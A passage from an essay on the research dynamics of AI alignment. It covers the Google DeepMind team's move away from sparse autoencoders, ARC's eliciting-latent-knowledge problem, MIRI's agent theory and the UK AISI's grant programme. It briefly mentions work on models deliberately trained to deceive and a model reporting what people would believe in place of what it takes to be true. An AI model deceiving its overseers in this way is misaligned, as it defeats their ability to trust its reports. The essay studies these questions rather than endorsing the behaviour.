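The linear probe did best, scoring 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of harmful from harmless requests. The classifiers built on a few features also did nearly perfectly on familiar data, but less well on the unfamiliar data. The features did help the team find a flaw in its data. The harmless examples included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a classifier could have done well just by detecting question marks.

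This experiment was one of several reasons the team changed direction. Several other attempts to use sparse autoencoders had failed, and the successes seemed narrow or contrived. Other groups running similar tests at the same time mostly found the same thing. The team suggested that interpretability researchers had invested somewhat too much in the method.

Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed about what the experiment showed, replying that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this task. Marks thought the method could be more useful where people have no data that separates wanted from unwanted behaviour. One example was distinguishing a model that reports what it takes to be the right answer from one that reports what a person would believe. This is the problem ARC had set with the diamond in the vault, so the hard part of interpretability may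 be much the same as ARC's problem.

Google DeepMind's departure looks a little like Elton's, because a strong team published on an accessible stage and then moved on. But Elton knows the next stage can be solved and leaves because the reward for solving it is too small, whereas Smith and colleagues left because they had begun to doubt that sparse autoencoders would get them to the next stage. They moved to other safety work, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive.

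They also published their reasons, so others could stop working on sparse autoencoders or try to fix the method's specific faults. If their doubts were right, it would be good for fewer people to work on the method, but anyone who measured deterrence by counting departures would mistake this for harm.

The work continued after publication. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 66 studies from 2026 and 53 from 2025, though they pointed out that these figures describe only the studies they selected and don't measure growth. The results were mixed. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a direct edit to its internal activity scored 84.5, while a similar edit made through a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3, although the two edits also acted on different parts of the model. In several other tests, some standard measures of how interpretable the features were gave similar scores for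 a trained model and a randomised one.

Researchers found serious faults in a popular method within about two years of its early successes with language models, which is a kind of progress. They have not achieved the original goal of completely breaking down a model's activity into concepts that people can understand. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that the Google DeepMind team he leads now prefers work that it can test on current models and connect to a specific safety goal. The history so far doesn't show whether this shift is a sensible correction or another example of people moving towards visible progress.

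Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, remained more optimistic. In April 2025, a month after the Google DeepMind announcement, he called for more work on interpretability and thought it could produce something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years.

### Paying outsiders to work on open problems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, set out to bring people into alignment from other fields. It published a list of research questions and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million to work on them. The two main questions were how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The second is closer to the hard core of alignment. AISI welcomed applications from people who were only beginning to explore the subject, and said that solving the problem would need experts from many fields who might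 never have considered it.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. For comparison, an estimated 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, or at most 7.5 percent of the applications. The successful projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, allows an average of about £450,000 per project.

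The grants went to projects in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Some went to very established people, including the leading economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They and their colleagues are applying the economic theory of rules, incentives and information to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember and deliberately forget.

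Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a method that could make training outcomes easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

The programme is good evidence that strong researchers from outside the field will work on alignment under the right conditions. It is much weaker evidence that published partial results attract them, because AISI also offered money and computing power. In the Bergstrom model, a grant lowers the entry cost and makes losing a race less serious, since a funded economist can pay her team even if someone else publishes first.

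The newcomers also seem to have started with methods they already knew. Silverstein had developed the training method with a colleague, and the economists are using the standard tools of their subject. This makes it easier to enter the field and may bring in ideas that alignment researchers lack, but it could also lead people towards the parts of the problem that suit their tools. AISI judged the applications partly on feasibility, which makes sense for a funder with public money but disadvantages anyone who wants to spend years on a question without a promising method.

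AISI announced the grants on 20 February 2026, less than ten months ago, so it is too early to judge whether the projects will solve anything important or whether the researchers will stay after the money runs out. The influx may also be hard to repeat. AISI originally planned another round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely this year. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

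### How the cases fit the three views

If sharing partial results drives people away, researchers should leave after the easy stage. If it matches credit to difficulty, progress should be faster, and if it attracts people, many new researchers should join. The following table compares these predictions with what happened.

| Case | Did people leave after the easy stage? | Was progress faster? | Did new people come? |
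|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Probably some contestants, but there is no record | Many new proposals, but the problem is still open | Yes, with 197 proposals in about two months |
| MIRI's agent theory | MIRI left in 2024, after years of withholding most results | No sign of it under either policy | Few, even when MIRI published |
| Sparse autoencoders | Google DeepMind moved on after disappointing tests | Researchers found the method's faults quickly | Yes, in large numbers |
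| The Alignment Project | Too early to know | Too early to know | Yes, with more than 800 applications |

The easiest prediction to confirm is that publishing partial results attracts more researchers, and three of the four cases fit it. In each of those three, newcomers also got prize money and a clear test, ready-made dictionaries, or a grant. MIRI's published theory came with no comparable help, and few machine learning researchers followed it up. This suggests that sharing work attracts people mainly when it gives them an easy place to start. But four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and MIRI's work was unfashionable for other reasons too.

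The most abstract problems also drew the fewest new researchers. Many people proposed training strategies or improved dictionaries, but far fewer appear to have worked on the mathematics of agents. The newcomers may still have helped with the hardest problems, since Marks and others hope that better interpretability will eventually separate what a model represents from what people would believe, but none of the cases shows that this has happened.

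Cases that match the Bergstrom argument are harder to find. A matching case needs a researcher who takes credit for an early stage of a problem, leaves a later stage undone, and would have kept working if only a full solution counted. MIRI and Google DeepMind both changed direction because they had lost confidence in an approach. The ELK contestants may have left after collecting their prizes, but they had come for a contest that rewarded partial results. The pattern could still be common among individual researchers, whose career decisions are less publicly documented than those of organisations.

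Sparse autoencoders are one fairly good example of sharing speeding up work. Their inventors published the method, so Google DeepMind and other groups could test it against simpler ones, and everyone could learn from the disappointing results. But these groups did much of the testing in parallel, so publication did not prevent duplicated effort. Finding a method's faults quickly also does not show that the whole problem will be solved sooner.

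In none of these cases can we compare what happened with what would have happened if the same researchers had withheld the same results. Nobody knows how many people would have worked on the vault problem if ARC had kept its report private, or whether a few of them would have gone further by working alone. The field was also growing. The estimated number of people working full-time on technical AI safety rose from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, and the grants itemised in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* rose from about $128 million in 2014–2019 to $335 million between 2024 and mid-2026. More people would probably have started working on most alignment problems over this period under any rule about publishing.

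MIRI's research provides the closest thing to a comparison between publishing and withholding results. In 2018, MIRI planned to continue its older work on agent foundations, parts of which it had published, alongside new research that it kept private. Six years later it turned away from technical research altogether, so neither publishing nor withholding kept it working on these problems.
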